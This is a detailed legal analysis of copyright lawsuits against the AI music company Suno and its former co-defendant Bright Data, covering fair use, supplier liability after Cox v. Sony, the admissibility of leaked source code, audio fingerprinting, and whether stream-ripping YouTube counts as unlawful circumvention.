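Suno's first and most important defense is fair use. It describes its copying as part of a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public", used to create "an ultimately non-infringing new product". Suno argues, roughly, that nobody listens to the copies in the training data. It says the model extracts "statistical insights" about how music sounds, and that copyright does not protect a style or genre. It adds that users receive new songs, and that the labels do not allege those songs infringe their recordings.

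That last step may be harder to rely on against a publisher, because a new song can infringe an old composition without infringing any recording of it. The country musician Tony Justice has also brought a claim over Suno's output, and Judge Saylor has refused to dismiss it, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. So Suno may have to defend the words "non-infringing" in a way the labels' case has not required.

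Suno regards the dispute over how it obtained the files as a distraction from fair use. When the labels tried to add the circumvention claim, Suno's lawyers called it "a gambit to try to evade application of the fair use doctrine", Music Business Worldwide reported. They also argued that the law bars bypassing controls on access to a work but not controls on copying it. Judge Saylor let the labels add the claim. The two defences Suno has added since 2024 concern the labels' standing, or legal entitlement, to bring that claim.

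The second defence combines copyright misuse with unclean hands. Misuse prevents owners from enforcing a copyright while they are abusing it, for instance by breaking antitrust law. Unclean hands is broader and lets a court refuse relief to a plaintiff who has behaved wrongly in the same matter. Suno alleges that the labels have "engaged in anticompetitive activities" that extend a monopoly over music. The wording has not changed since August 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide, and Suno does not specify the activities in its answer. The accusation would be harder to make against Reservoir, which is far smaller than Universal or Sony. Suno would need to show that Reservoir itself had misused its copyrights.

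Innocent infringement would reduce the damages without defeating the claim. If Suno did not know it was infringing and had no reason to think so, the court could award as little as $200 per work. For Reservoir's 1,050 songs that would be $210,000, compared with the $157.5 million it claims for infringement. Suno can't easily say it didn't know the music was under copyright, because it told the court in 2024 that its data "presumably included" the labels' recordings. It would have to argue that it reasonably believed the copying was fair use. Proof that it used proxies to avoid YouTube's blocks would weaken that argument, though someone can expect a website to object to downloading and still think the law permits it.

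Suno also pleads that some claims are too old. Copyright owners have three years to sue. Suno admits that it launched a test version of its music generator in July 2023, so it must have copied the music for that version more than three years before Reservoir filed its complaint in October 2026. Some of the leaked code also dates from 2023, so its age could help Suno after all. But federal courts in California generally count the three years from when the owner discovered the copying or reasonably should have. Even if Reservoir should have known as soon as the labels sued in June 2024, it filed in time.

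Suno also pleads that the labels do not own some of the works, that others are in the public domain, that registrations are invalid, and that it had an express or implied licence. Reservoir seems to have prepared for the ownership and registration defences by listing only registered songs that it says it controls. Suno's remaining defences are that any copying was trivial, the plaintiffs suffered no provable injury, money would be an adequate remedy, and doctrines such as waiver or unreasonable delay bar the claims.

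Suno plans to replace the models it is defending in court. On 10 August 2026 it announced models "developed in partnership with the music industry" and said it would retire all earlier models when the new ones launched, according to Music Business Worldwide. An order to destroy the old model weights would then harm Suno less, provided the new models do not depend on the old ones or their data. Retiring the old models would not remove any liability for copies already made.

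On the same day, Suno published terms of service that prohibit users from saving its songs by any means other than its own download channel, such as "recording or stream ripping." Reservoir's lawyers could use this rule to argue that Suno understands why a music service would object to ripping. The rule doesn't affect whether ripping from YouTube is illegal, since a company's terms can prohibit things that the law allows.

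### Where Reservoir's case stands

Judge Rita Lin is probably hearing Reservoir's case. She was already presiding over Round Hill's suit against Suno, and on 9 October her court related Gerencia's suit to it, according to PayAuthors. Related cases remain separate but go to the same judge. ChatGPT Is Eating the World has since reported that she presides over all five music cases against Suno in the Northern District of California.

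That undated post does not name the five suits. Those by Round Hill, Gerencia and Reservoir would make three. The other two may be the suits by the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music, which Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* places in federal court in California without specifying the district.

As of 6 December 2026, no public report had mentioned Suno filing an answer, a motion to dismiss or a motion to transfer in the Reservoir, Round Hill or Gerencia cases. Suno may have made filings that went unreported, since the Round Hill docket already had 44 entries by 19 October.

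Suno's silence in Reservoir's case is unremarkable. A defendant normally has 21 days to respond after the plaintiff formally delivers the complaint, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if it agrees to skip formal delivery. If Suno agreed to that, its response would not be due until 21 December at the earliest. Round Hill sued on 17 August, so even the 60-day period should have ended in October unless the parties agreed on an extension or the court set a new date. Suno's spokespeople had not commented on Round Hill's suit by 18 August, when La Nación published *Una editorial musical demanda a Anthropic y Suno* (2026).

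Suno could ask to move Reservoir's case to Massachusetts, where it is headquartered and did not contest venue in the labels' first suit. But Judge Saylor has allowed circumvention claims by the labels and Justice to proceed there, which gives Suno a reason to prefer a judge who has not yet ruled on the issue.

Suno could also ask Judge Lin to wait. On 30 October it asked Judge Saylor to pause the labels' second suit until he decides whether either side should win the first without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). That decision is expected to depend on fair use. The deadline for motions seeking that decision was 9 April 2027, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, and the parties have since proposed moving it to 22 June. If Judge Lin agreed to a similar pause, Suno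 might not have to say whether it used Bright Data until the second half of 2027 or later.

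## Bright Data's position and why it is not a defendant

Bright Data must know whether Suno was a customer, and for two months it was a defendant in lawsuits that could have forced it to disclose this. Two music companies, Round Hill and Gerencia, sued it alongside Suno in August 2026 and dropped it as a defendant on 19 October. Reservoir, which has the same lead lawyer as those companies, sued Suno alone two days later.

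### What the company sells and what it has said

Bright Data is based in Netanya, Israel, and its American subsidiary has offices in Manhattan and San Francisco. It sells to businesses, including AI developers. Some rent its proxies and scraping tools to collect data themselves, while others buy datasets Bright Data has already collected.

That difference matters in a copyright case because a customer who rents a proxy decides what to download and makes the copy. If Bright Data collects audio files and sells them, it makes copies too. Gerencia 360 Music quotes a Bright Data web page offering "Separated audio tracks in m4a", a common audio format, for training AI models. But the lawyers visited that page in July 2026, so it doesn't show what Bright Data was selling in 2023 and 2024. 404 Media linked Suno only to the company's proxies.

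Gerencia also says that Bright Data's revenue passed $300 million in 2025, growing 50% in a year. Music Business Worldwide noted that the report Gerencia cites describes the figure as annualised recurring revenue. That measure projects the current rate of repeat income over a full year, so Bright Data may have earned less than $300 million in 2025.

Bright Data told Music Business Worldwide in August that it was reviewing Round Hill's complaint, and it repeated the statement after Gerencia sued, according to the outlet's *Suno and Bright Data sued again by ‘Blurred Lines’ lawyer Richard Busch* (2026). A spokesperson said the company "provides access to publicly available information on the open internet" and called such access "legally recognized and well established". In the statement, the company neither confirmed nor denied that Suno was a customer, and it did not address the leaked code.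 No comment from Bright Data on Reservoir's suit had been found by 6 December 2026.

### The suits by Round Hill and Gerencia

Round Hill Music and five affiliated companies sued Suno and Bright Data on 17 August. The six companies own or control, in whole or in part, 14,364 compositions and 16,873 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*. They listed 500 compositions as a representative sample and said they might later add ten thousand works or more. Their lead lawyer, Richard Busch, also signed Reservoir's complaint, as Rijo reported.

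Round Hill accused Bright Data of contributory infringement, which means being legally responsible for contributing to someone else's infringement. It put this claim at $75 million, or $150,000 for each of the 500 compositions. The $150,000 figure is the most a court can award per work, and only for wilful infringement. Round Hill said the services Bright Data had provided to Suno were "only good for copyright infringement". It explained the suit's timing by saying nobody outside the companies knew of Bright Data's role until 404 Media published its article in July.

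Gerencia followed on 31 August with the same lawyers and much of the same wording. It claimed $66.6 million from Bright Data for contributory infringement of 444 works, and another $66.6 million from Suno for directly infringing the same works. It probably could not have collected both sums, because the Copyright Act allows only one statutory award per work when defendants are jointly liable for infringing it.

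Gerencia also accused Bright Data of circumventing access controls, selling tools to do so and removing credits. It did not accuse Bright Data of direct infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Suno sued again* (2026) lists that claim against Suno only. This is odd, because Gerencia alleged that Bright Data might have scraped the songs itself and supplied them to Suno as datasets. If it did, Bright Data copied the songs and could be liable without proof of intent. Gerencia made this allegation in its contributory claim, where intent matters a great deal.

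### When a supplier is liable for a customer's copying

The Copyright Act does not say when a supplier is liable for a customer's infringement, so courts have developed the rules. In *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a company made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben-Hur* and sold it to distributors, who passed it on to theatres. The Supreme Court held the company liable for the screenings because its advertisements had encouraged them. The Court also remarked that a seller of liquor does not become an accomplice just by knowing that the buyer plans to use it illegally.

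From 1971, lower courts applied a broader test, under which a supplier could be liable if it knew of an infringement and "materially contributed" to it, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, by the law professor Ochoa (2026). The Supreme Court limited liability for selling equipment in its 1984 decision on Sony's Betamax video recorder. Some people used the recorder to infringe, but many recorded a programme to watch later, which the Court considered fair use. It held, by five to four, that Sony was not liable, because the machine was capable of substantial lawful uses.

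In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that file-sharing software companies could be liable even though their software had lawful uses, because there was evidence that they had promoted it as a tool for infringement.

The U.S. Supreme Court issued the latest decision, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, on 25 March 2026, less than five months before Round Hill sued. Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices of infringement by its customers. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

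The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended customers to use the service to infringe. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service is "tailored" to infringement, with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

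Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but did not join that reasoning. Sotomayor argued for keeping the material contribution test, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers.

### How the claim against Bright Data fares under Cox

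Gerencia's contributory claim looks weak after Cox, which its lawyers never mention. They describe the "knows and materially contributes" test as well established, citing a 2007 appeals court ruling and an October 2025 ruling against Anthropic, both issued before Cox.

Their evidence of knowledge is also thinner than the evidence against Cox. They rely on Bright Data's dealings with AI companies and years of publicity about AI training and copyright to infer that it knew what Suno was doing. Cox had received notices tied to the internet addresses of particular subscribers, and the Supreme Court still found knowledge insufficient for liability.

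The phrase "only good for copyright infringement" comes closer to what Cox requires because it resembles the test for a service tailored to infringement. But proxies also have lawful uses. Gerencia acknowledges in its complaint that collecting public information that isn't under copyright is "vastly different" from copying songs, which implies that the same tools can do both.

The lawyers might reply that they meant only the services Bright Data sold to Suno, not its whole business. That argument would be much stronger if Bright Data had built Suno a special tool for downloading commercial music than if Suno rented the same proxies as everyone else, because the Court in the Betamax case considered what the machine could do rather than what one buyer did with it.

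Gerencia could also argue that Bright Data encouraged infringement through its advertising. Gerencia quotes one slogan, "One API call. Any website. Zero blocks." (An API call is a request that one program sends to another.) Bright Data is promising customers that they can get past blocks, but it isn't suggesting that they copy anything illegally. The advertisement for audio tracks is more useful to Gerencia because it concerns copying sound for AI training. But the recommended uses include speech recognition, and many recordings of speech are licensed or in the public domain.

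Better evidence would be a sales message to Suno, for example one in which a Bright Data employee offered to help it download songs it had no licence to use. Nothing of that kind has appeared in the reporting on the leak. In its defence, Bright Data could point to its compliance checks on customers, if those checks existed when Suno was collecting its data.

The Cox decision left open another basis for supplier liability, vicarious infringement, which applies to a company that can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. An appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious infringement because it did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. Bright Data may differ because it charges for its Web Unlocker tool by the successful request, so it earns more when a customer scrapes more. But Gerencia did not bring a vicarious claim, and it would still have had to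 show that Bright Data could supervise what Suno downloaded.

Cox also concerned only liability for copyright infringement. Section 1201 separately bans selling tools or services for getting past access controls if they are primarily designed for that purpose, have little other commercial use, or are knowingly marketed for it. The "zero blocks" slogan would help Gerencia more here, because getting past blocks is close to what the section forbids. Gerencia would still have to show that the blocks legally count as access controls, as Reservoir must in its case against Suno.

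### The defence that the data was public

Court rulings give some support to Bright Data's claim that the law recognises access to public web data. Meta sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram, and X Corp., which owns X (formerly Twitter), sued it for scraping posts and selling scraped data and tools. Bright Data won important rulings in both cases in 2024, in the federal court where Reservoir has now sued Suno.

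In *Meta v. Bright Data*, Judge Edward Chen based his January 2024 ruling on the wording of Meta's terms of service, which he found did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had not produced evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in.

Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* in May 2024, Bright Data's second such win that year, as MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reported. X had relied on state contract and tort law. Alsup held that X had not adequately alleged harm from Bright Data's access to its systems. He also objected, in a passage quoted by The Hindu, that X was trying to create a "private copyright system". X was claiming a copyright owner's power to exclude others from publicly available material without holding the rights needed to do so. Gerencia's complaint summarises the case as a finding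 that Bright Data did not break X's terms, which leaves out most of this reasoning.

Neither judge decided whether a company may copy songs without a licence or ruled on a claim under section 1201. Meta and X were trying to control material that mostly belonged to their users. If anything, Alsup's reasoning helps Reservoir, which is suing over copyrights it says it controls.

The rulings do support Bright Data on the narrower point that breaking a website's terms of service is separate from infringing copyright. If Suno scraped YouTube in breach of its terms, that alone would not make Suno or its proxy supplier liable to Reservoir. But neither Suno nor Bright Data can defeat an infringement claim just by calling the scraped material public.

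### Why the plaintiffs may have dropped it

Round Hill and Gerencia each dropped Bright Data from their cases with a one-page notice. PayAuthors reports that the notices give no reason and mention no settlement. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff can drop a defendant this way without the judge's permission only before the defendant has answered the complaint or asked for summary judgment. Bright Data therefore left both cases before the court's rules required it to say whether Suno was its customer.

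The dismissals were without prejudice, so both companies may sue Bright Data again. If a court accepts that they could not have known of its role before the 404 Media article, the three-year limit would run until July 2029. If they sued again and dropped the same claims by notice a second time, they would normally be barred from bringing them again.

The Cox decision may be one reason. *Music Publishers Drop Verizon Copyright Lawsuit* (Media Confidential, 2026) reports that Universal, Warner and Sony had already cited a recent Supreme Court ruling on providers' liability when they dropped a similar case against the internet provider Verizon in April. But they gave up those claims permanently, whereas Round Hill and Gerencia kept the right to sue again. Cox also can't fully explain why Gerencia dropped its claims over circumvention and credits, since it did not change the law on either. And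 both companies sued months after the decision, though their lawyers may have reconsidered after hearing from Bright Data's.

The plaintiffs may also have made a private deal with Bright Data. For example, Bright Data could have offered records of Suno's account in return for leaving the case, or agreed to extend the deadline for suing it. There is no public evidence of such a deal, but the plaintiffs would not have had to disclose one in their notices.

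Reservoir may also have left Bright Data out to get a faster case. Bright Data would have brought its own lawyers and probably filed its own motion to dismiss, and formally serving papers on a company in Israel can take months. Jurisdiction would have been less of a worry, because Alsup had already rejected Bright Data's objection to the California court's jurisdiction in the X case, citing the company's San Francisco sales office. Suno, valued at $5.4 billion, can probably pay a large judgment without a second defendant.

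The lawyers may also have wanted better evidence before suing Bright Data. Their public evidence that Suno used Bright Data comes from one news article. They could get Suno's contracts, invoices and messages in discovery, then decide whether Bright Data had done more than rent out proxies.

Reservoir might have left Bright Data out for any of these reasons too, since Busch's team had dropped the company only two days earlier. Reservoir has not publicly explained its decision. Its claims against Suno do not depend on Bright Data being liable, because a company can infringe copyright using a tool that its supplier sold lawfully.

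Leaving Bright Data out of the suit could make its records harder to get. A defendant has to answer the other side's requests for documents, wherever it keeps them. Reservoir can still subpoena the American subsidiary, but if only the Israeli parent holds the records, Reservoir may have to request them through the Israeli courts.

Those records could show when Suno was a customer, how much data it moved and which websites it contacted. They may be less useful for identifying songs, because the operator of an ordinary proxy can normally see which website an encrypted connection goes to but not which page or file. Records from Web Unlocker could be more specific, because customers give that tool the full address of each page they want.

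## Whether the leaked code can prove that these songs were copied

Reservoir can probably use 404 Media's article to help its complaint survive a motion to dismiss, but it would need the files themselves to put the leaked code before a jury. Even then, the code might show only that Suno collected music in bulk, because none of the reported passages names a Reservoir song.

### Citing a news report in a complaint

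At the pleading stage, Suno can't defeat an allegation just by objecting that it came from a news article. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure still requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a complaint. Each factual claim must either have evidence behind it or be likely to have some after discovery, and the lawyers must specifically identify any claim of the second kind. 404 Media quoted file contents and exact figures, and Suno confirmed the theft of source code, so allegations based on the article should meet that standard. In *In re McKesson HBOC Securities Litigation* (2000), a judge in the court where Reservoir sued was willing to credit newspaper articles cited in a complaint if they were detailed enough to seem reliable.

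Judge Saylor has already let other plaintiffs use Suno's general conduct to support claims about their own songs. Tony Justice and other independent artists offered about 100 examples of Suno output that resembled other people's songs. Suno argued that the artists had to identify output resembling their own songs, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026), but the court ruled that they did not have to do so that early in the case. Reservoir is making an inference about what went into the model, not its output, but it also reasons from a general pattern to particular songs.

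### What the rules of evidence require at trial

Reservoir would have to authenticate the code, which under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence means offering enough evidence for a jury to find that the code is what Reservoir claims. This standard is low, but the obvious witness is ellie.191, an anonymous hacker who could have altered the files and is unlikely to testify. A Suno engineer could confirm under oath that the files are genuine. An expert could also compare them with Suno's own copies by computing a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify such a comparison in writing.

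Suno could also object that the code is hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. A programmer's comment that a dataset holds 113,879 hours of YouTube music fits that definition. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement, but Rule 801(d)(2) exempts an opposing party's own statements, including those its employees make about their work while they are employed. Reservoir would need evidence beyond the comment itself to show that a Suno employee wrote it. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, normally records who made each change and when, so Suno's own records could show who wrote the comment.

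Some of the code isn't hearsay. An instruction to download a file isn't a claim that could be true or false, and a total that a program counted automatically isn't a person's statement. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the California court, held in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) that the hearsay rule did not cover a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically.

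The 404 Media article is much harder to use as evidence, because it contains a reporter's statements about the files. Suno's employees did not write it, so the exemption for a party's own statements doesn't cover it. In *Larez v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), the Ninth Circuit treated newspaper quotations from the city's police chief, a defendant in the case, as hearsay because the reporters had not testified. Reservoir could try to call 404 Media's reporter. But under *Shoen v. Shoen* (1993), journalists in the Ninth Circuit have a qualified privilege against disclosing their material in civil cases, which a party can overcome only after exhausting other reasonable sources.

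Rule 1002 also generally requires a party that wants to prove what a document says to produce the document or a reliable copy, and an article quoting a few lines is neither. Rule 1004 allows other evidence if the opponent controlled the original, had notice that it would be needed and failed to produce it. Suno could therefore gain little by withholding the code and then objecting to the article.

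### Evidence that a third party stole

American courts have no general rule against stolen evidence in civil cases. Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. The best-known exclusion applies to evidence that the police obtain through an illegal search, not to evidence stolen by private people. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft. The federal appeals court in Atlanta applied the same principle in *United States v. Steiger* (2003), where an anonymous hacker had broken into a suspect's computer and sent the police what he found. The court refused to suppress the resulting evidence.

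Judges in civil cases can still use their general power over the proceedings to stop a party from using stolen documents. The closest decision to Reservoir's situation is *In re Ashley Madison Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2016). Hackers had published internal documents from the company behind the dating site Ashley Madison, including emails with its lawyers. Customers suing the company had taken no part in the hack, but wanted to use the documents and news articles quoting them in their complaint. Judge John Ross of the federal court in eastern Missouri barred them because he thought that letting them benefit from the hack would taint the case.

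Suno could cite that ruling against Reservoir even at the pleading stage, since Reservoir also relies on journalism about hacked files. But the ruling does not bind the California court, and the emails in that case raised a concern about confidential legal advice that source code comments do not. Striking the passages would also do limited damage to Reservoir's case, because Reservoir would still have Suno's 2024 description of its training data and its later admission that it took audio from YouTube.

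Reservoir's position would be worse if it had helped with the theft. In *Xyngular v. Schenkel* (2016), a federal judge in Utah dismissed a shareholder's claims as a sanction after finding that he had improperly obtained the company's documents before suing. Nothing public suggests that Reservoir had any contact with ellie.191. Its lawyers also have a good reason not to ask the hacker for the files now, because federal trade secret law can make a person liable for acquiring a secret they know someone else stole. Suno could argue that its source code is a trade secret.

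### Getting the same code from Suno

Discovery could make the leaked code unnecessary as evidence. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, Reservoir can ask Suno for the source code that collected its training data and the records that code produced. Suno could object to the breadth of a request but probably not to all access, because the code bears directly on what Suno copied. The Northern District of California has a model order for sensitive cases that lets the other side's experts inspect source code on a secured computer with no internet connection.

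Code that Suno handed over in the lawsuit would also avoid most of the evidence problems, because nobody would need to rely on the hacker or the reporter. In *Maljack Productions v. GoodTimes Home Video* (1996), the Ninth Circuit accepted documents as authentic because the party objecting to them had handed them over.

The labels have already obtained evidence this way. UMG Recordings' *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026) cites Suno's answer to an interrogatory, a written question that a party must answer under oath, as its source for the download tools Suno used. A confidentiality order may limit what the labels can share with Reservoir, but Reservoir can ask Suno for copies of what it gave them.

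Suno told 404 Media that the stolen code was no longer in use, but Suno should still have a copy because a company must keep relevant records once it faces a lawsuit. The hacker took the files in November 2025, seventeen months after the labels sued. According to PayAuthors, Suno told Judge Saylor in October 2026 that it was preserving relevant data. If the code has disappeared, Reservoir could ask for sanctions.

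The leak would still be useful in discovery because Reservoir could request the "youtube_music" file and the nine datasets by name. If Suno hands over code without them, Reservoir will know that something is missing.

### From bulk totals to named songs

Even if a jury accepted every figure in the code, the figures would not identify the songs in Exhibit A. YouTube Music advertises more than 100 million songs, so the 2,013,545 clips in the youtube_music file would be at most about 2% of its catalogue. If Suno had chosen the clips at random, a composition with one recording on the service would have had about a 2% chance of being included. The chance that at least one recording was included would rise to about 18% for a composition with ten recordings and just over 50% for one with about 35.

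Suno probably did not choose recordings at random. A program that collects music through charts, playlists or lists of artists will find hits first, which favours Reservoir. But this calculation shows why Suno's own statement that its data includes tens of millions of recordings is better evidence of copying than the leaked totals.

Download records would be far more useful than totals. YT-DLP can save an information file with each video's title, uploader and YouTube identifier. It can also keep a list of identifiers to avoid downloading the same video twice. If Suno used either option and kept the results, Reservoir could look up its songs one by one. Some videos will have disappeared from YouTube since 2023, but the saved titles would often be enough to identify the songs.

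A download record would still not prove that a song was used to train the model. According to UMG Recordings, developers of such models, including Suno, first remove duplicates and poor-quality files from their data. But downloading a song makes a copy whether or not anyone later trains on it. If the song was removed before training, Suno would have to defend the download as fair use without being able to say that it contributed to the model.

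The evidence is weaker for the other platforms, because 404 Media tied the Bright Data proxies only to YouTube. This matters more for the circumvention claim than for the infringement claim, because if Suno saved "Ring of Fire" from Deezer, it copied the song however it fetched the file. But for Deezer and Genius, Reservoir has only the dataset labels and their hours, and no admission like the one Suno made about YouTube.

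Because the leaked files date from 2023 and 2024, they can show how Suno built its early models but not what it used for version 5.5 in 2026. Proving that Suno kept its early datasets and trained later models on them would require newer records.

### Matching the audio itself

Audio fingerprinting identifies recordings without relying on labels or file names, so it can identify a track that Suno stored without a title. The software measures features of the sound, such as which frequencies are strongest from moment to moment, reduces them to a compact fingerprint, and searches a database of known recordings for a match. The fingerprint usually survives compression and conversion to another format.

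The labels used this method after Suno let them inspect its training data. They ran the audio through Audible Magic, a widely used recognition tool, and say they found millions of their recordings. They chose to sue over 61,026 of them, in place of the 560 in their first complaint. Judge Saylor refused to let them add these recordings because fact discovery was nearly over, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026). The labels therefore listed 60,202 recordings in a second suit.

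Those matches are much stronger evidence than anything 404 Media reported, because each one connects a file in Suno's possession to a named recording. But they are still allegations that Suno has not admitted, and no court has ruled on their accuracy. According to PayAuthors, initial expert reports in the first case are due on 28 January 2027. Those reports may be the first chance for Suno's experts to challenge the method in detail.

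A fingerprint identifies a recording, so Reservoir would also have to show that the recording contains its composition. Nobody would seriously dispute that Judy Collins's version of "Both Sides Now" contains the song, and a single match to that recording would be enough to prove that Suno had copied it.

A failure to find a match would prove less than a match would. Fingerprinting recognises only recordings in its database, and a new performance of the same song has a different fingerprint, so it could miss an amateur's cover on YouTube. Software that compares melodies can find some covers, but it makes more mistakes. Reservoir could also search the training data for its lyrics, if Suno stored them as text or transcribed the singing.

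The labels listed their 60,202 recordings in an exhibit, which Reservoir can check for performances of its songs before it sees any training data. Columbia, which now belongs to Sony, released Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" and Miles Davis's "So What", so those recordings could be on the list. Collins's and Mitchell's early recordings of "Both Sides Now" and Madonna's "Papa Don't Preach" are less likely to appear because they came out on Warner labels, and Warner settled with Suno in 2025. A match would support an allegation in Reservoir's complaint, but Reservoir would need the underlying audio or an admission to prove it at trial.

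### What *The Atlantic*'s datasets would show

In June 2026, *The Atlantic* made four music datasets that AI developers have used publicly searchable. Together they contain about 21.2 million tracks, according to Hypebeast's *Bad Bunny, Taylor Swift Among 21 Million Artists*, whose headline wrongly calls the tracks artists. One dataset has 12 million tracks and another has 9 million.

For a publisher, searching by title has one advantage over fingerprinting, which is that it can turn up covers and live versions that would not match the fingerprint of the hit recording. But unrelated songs often share a title, so someone would have to check each result. A search for "So What" could return Pink's 2008 hit instead of Davis's tune.

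The larger difficulty is that finding a song in one of these datasets does not show that Suno had it. Hypebeast suggests that rights holders can use the records to check whether developers ingested their work, but its article does not connect any of the four datasets to Suno. Reservoir would need evidence that Suno downloaded a particular dataset, such as a line of code or an internal message. The dataset would then be very useful because its contents are known. Jamendo takes this approach in its lawsuit, accusing Suno of training on one identifiable collection.

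### Songs that come back out of the model

On 31 July 2026, a Munich court largely ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, which represents songwriters and publishers. According to the law firm CMS, the court found that Suno had trained on particular compositions, obtained partly by stream ripping, and that its service had included protected songs in its output to users. The judgment is not final and does not bind American courts.

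Suno's output can be good evidence for a publisher, because a recognisable melody or lyric points to the composition no matter which recording Suno copied. This evidence works best for songs that a model has partly memorised, which tend to be famous. The prompt also has to leave out the features being compared. Gerencia 360 Music gave Suno an English translation of the lyrics to its song "15 Besos" and requested the same regional Mexican style. Suno returned a song called "Quince Besos" with a male singer. Gerencia cites musical similarities, but its prompt supplied the words and the genre, so most of the resemblance it describes could have arisen without any training on the original.

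### Whether later lawsuits use the code or the article

The two August suits relied on 404 Media's reporting. The Gerencia 360 Music suit never cites a file, and the Round Hill suit uses the code as 404 Media reported it, according to Music Business Worldwide.

It is less clear whether the two November complaints quote the leaked files or the article. Elvis Presley Enterprises and several publishers sued Suno in the Northern District of California on 6 November over 859 compositions. Eight Mile Style and a related company sued the same day, through the same lawyers, over 269 compositions associated with Eminem. Hetzscholdt's *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT-6, lists "alleged leaked source code" among the kinds of evidence that plaintiffs are now combining, but does not specify whether these complaints quote either source.

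Eight Mile Style had added 108 songs to the suit by 23 November (Klein, 2026, *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*). Parties do not normally begin discovery so soon after a complaint, so the company had probably not inspected Suno's training data. Its longer list is therefore unlikely to be based on the kind of matching the labels did.

Reservoir's lawyers may have seen more of the code than their earlier complaints indicate. Reservoir's count of artist records from the YouTube Music workflow does not appear in the factual allegations that the same lawyers wrote for Gerencia, or in the long summary of 404 Media's article that Music Business Worldwide published in July. The lawyers may have taken the count from a part of the article that the summary left out. If they took it from the files, they would be better able to describe the code accurately, but Suno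 could ask how they got the files.

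## Whether getting past YouTube's cipher and bot defences was unlawful circumvention

Suno has admitted using YT-DLP to take audio from YouTube, so Reservoir's stream-ripping claim depends mainly on what YouTube's defences do and whether the law covers them. In 2026, several American judges let similar claims past the pleading stage based on the plaintiffs' description of the defences, before anyone had produced evidence of how they work.

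### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201(a)(1) makes it unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure can be easy to defeat and still effectively control access. It does so if people ordinarily have to apply information (such as a password), a process (such as a DVD player's decryption) or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work.

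Section 1201(b) concerns measures that protect an owner's rights in a work, such as the right to copy it. For these, Congress banned the trade in tools but not the act of getting past the measure:

| | Control on access | Control on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past it | Unlawful | Not covered |
| Supplying tools for getting past it | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Congress saw no need to ban getting past measures that only hinder copying, because copyright law already dealt with unlawful copying. If YouTube's rolling cipher is such a measure, Suno did not violate section 1201 by getting past it, even if every download infringed copyright.

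### Access to the song or access to the file

In their amended complaint, UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment say that each YouTube video has a visible address for the page where it plays and a hidden address for the underlying media file. YouTube encrypts the hidden address with an algorithm that it changes from time to time, so the labels call the cipher "rolling". They argue that the cipher controls access because nobody can reach the file without getting past it.

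Suno replies that nothing controls access to the labels' recordings on YouTube, because anyone can listen to them for free. It accused the labels of confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025).

The labels' wording helps Suno somewhat. They say YouTube designed the cipher to prevent or inhibit "downloading, copying, or distribution", which sounds like a control on copying. They also say it controls "access to copies" of the works, which blurs the statute's distinction between access and copying. But a measure can control both, as DVD encryption does by keeping unlicensed players from showing a film and people from copying it.

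### How YT-DLP deals with the cipher

YT-DLP is open source, so anyone can read how it works. When a browser opens a video page, YouTube sends it a scrambled code and the player, a program that contains instructions for unscrambling it. The player follows the instructions and adds the result to the media file's address. If the result is wrong, YouTube's server does not send the file. YT-DLP downloads the same player, finds and runs the unscrambling instructions, and uses the result to request the file.

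Suno can argue that YT-DLP only follows instructions that YouTube sends to every visitor, and so breaks no secret code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made that argument for YT-DL in 2020, after the record industry's trade body persuaded GitHub to take the program down. GitHub then restored it. Reservoir can argue that YouTube sends the instructions for its own player to use, and that a program that extracts them to save the file bypasses the player.

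The details may also depend on which version of YT-DLP Suno ran. In 2023 and 2024, YT-DLP could identify itself to YouTube's servers as YouTube's phone app, and the servers sometimes responded with file addresses that needed no unscrambling. If Suno got its audio that way, it could argue that it never encountered the cipher. Reservoir would probably answer that posing as the app was a way of avoiding the cipher.

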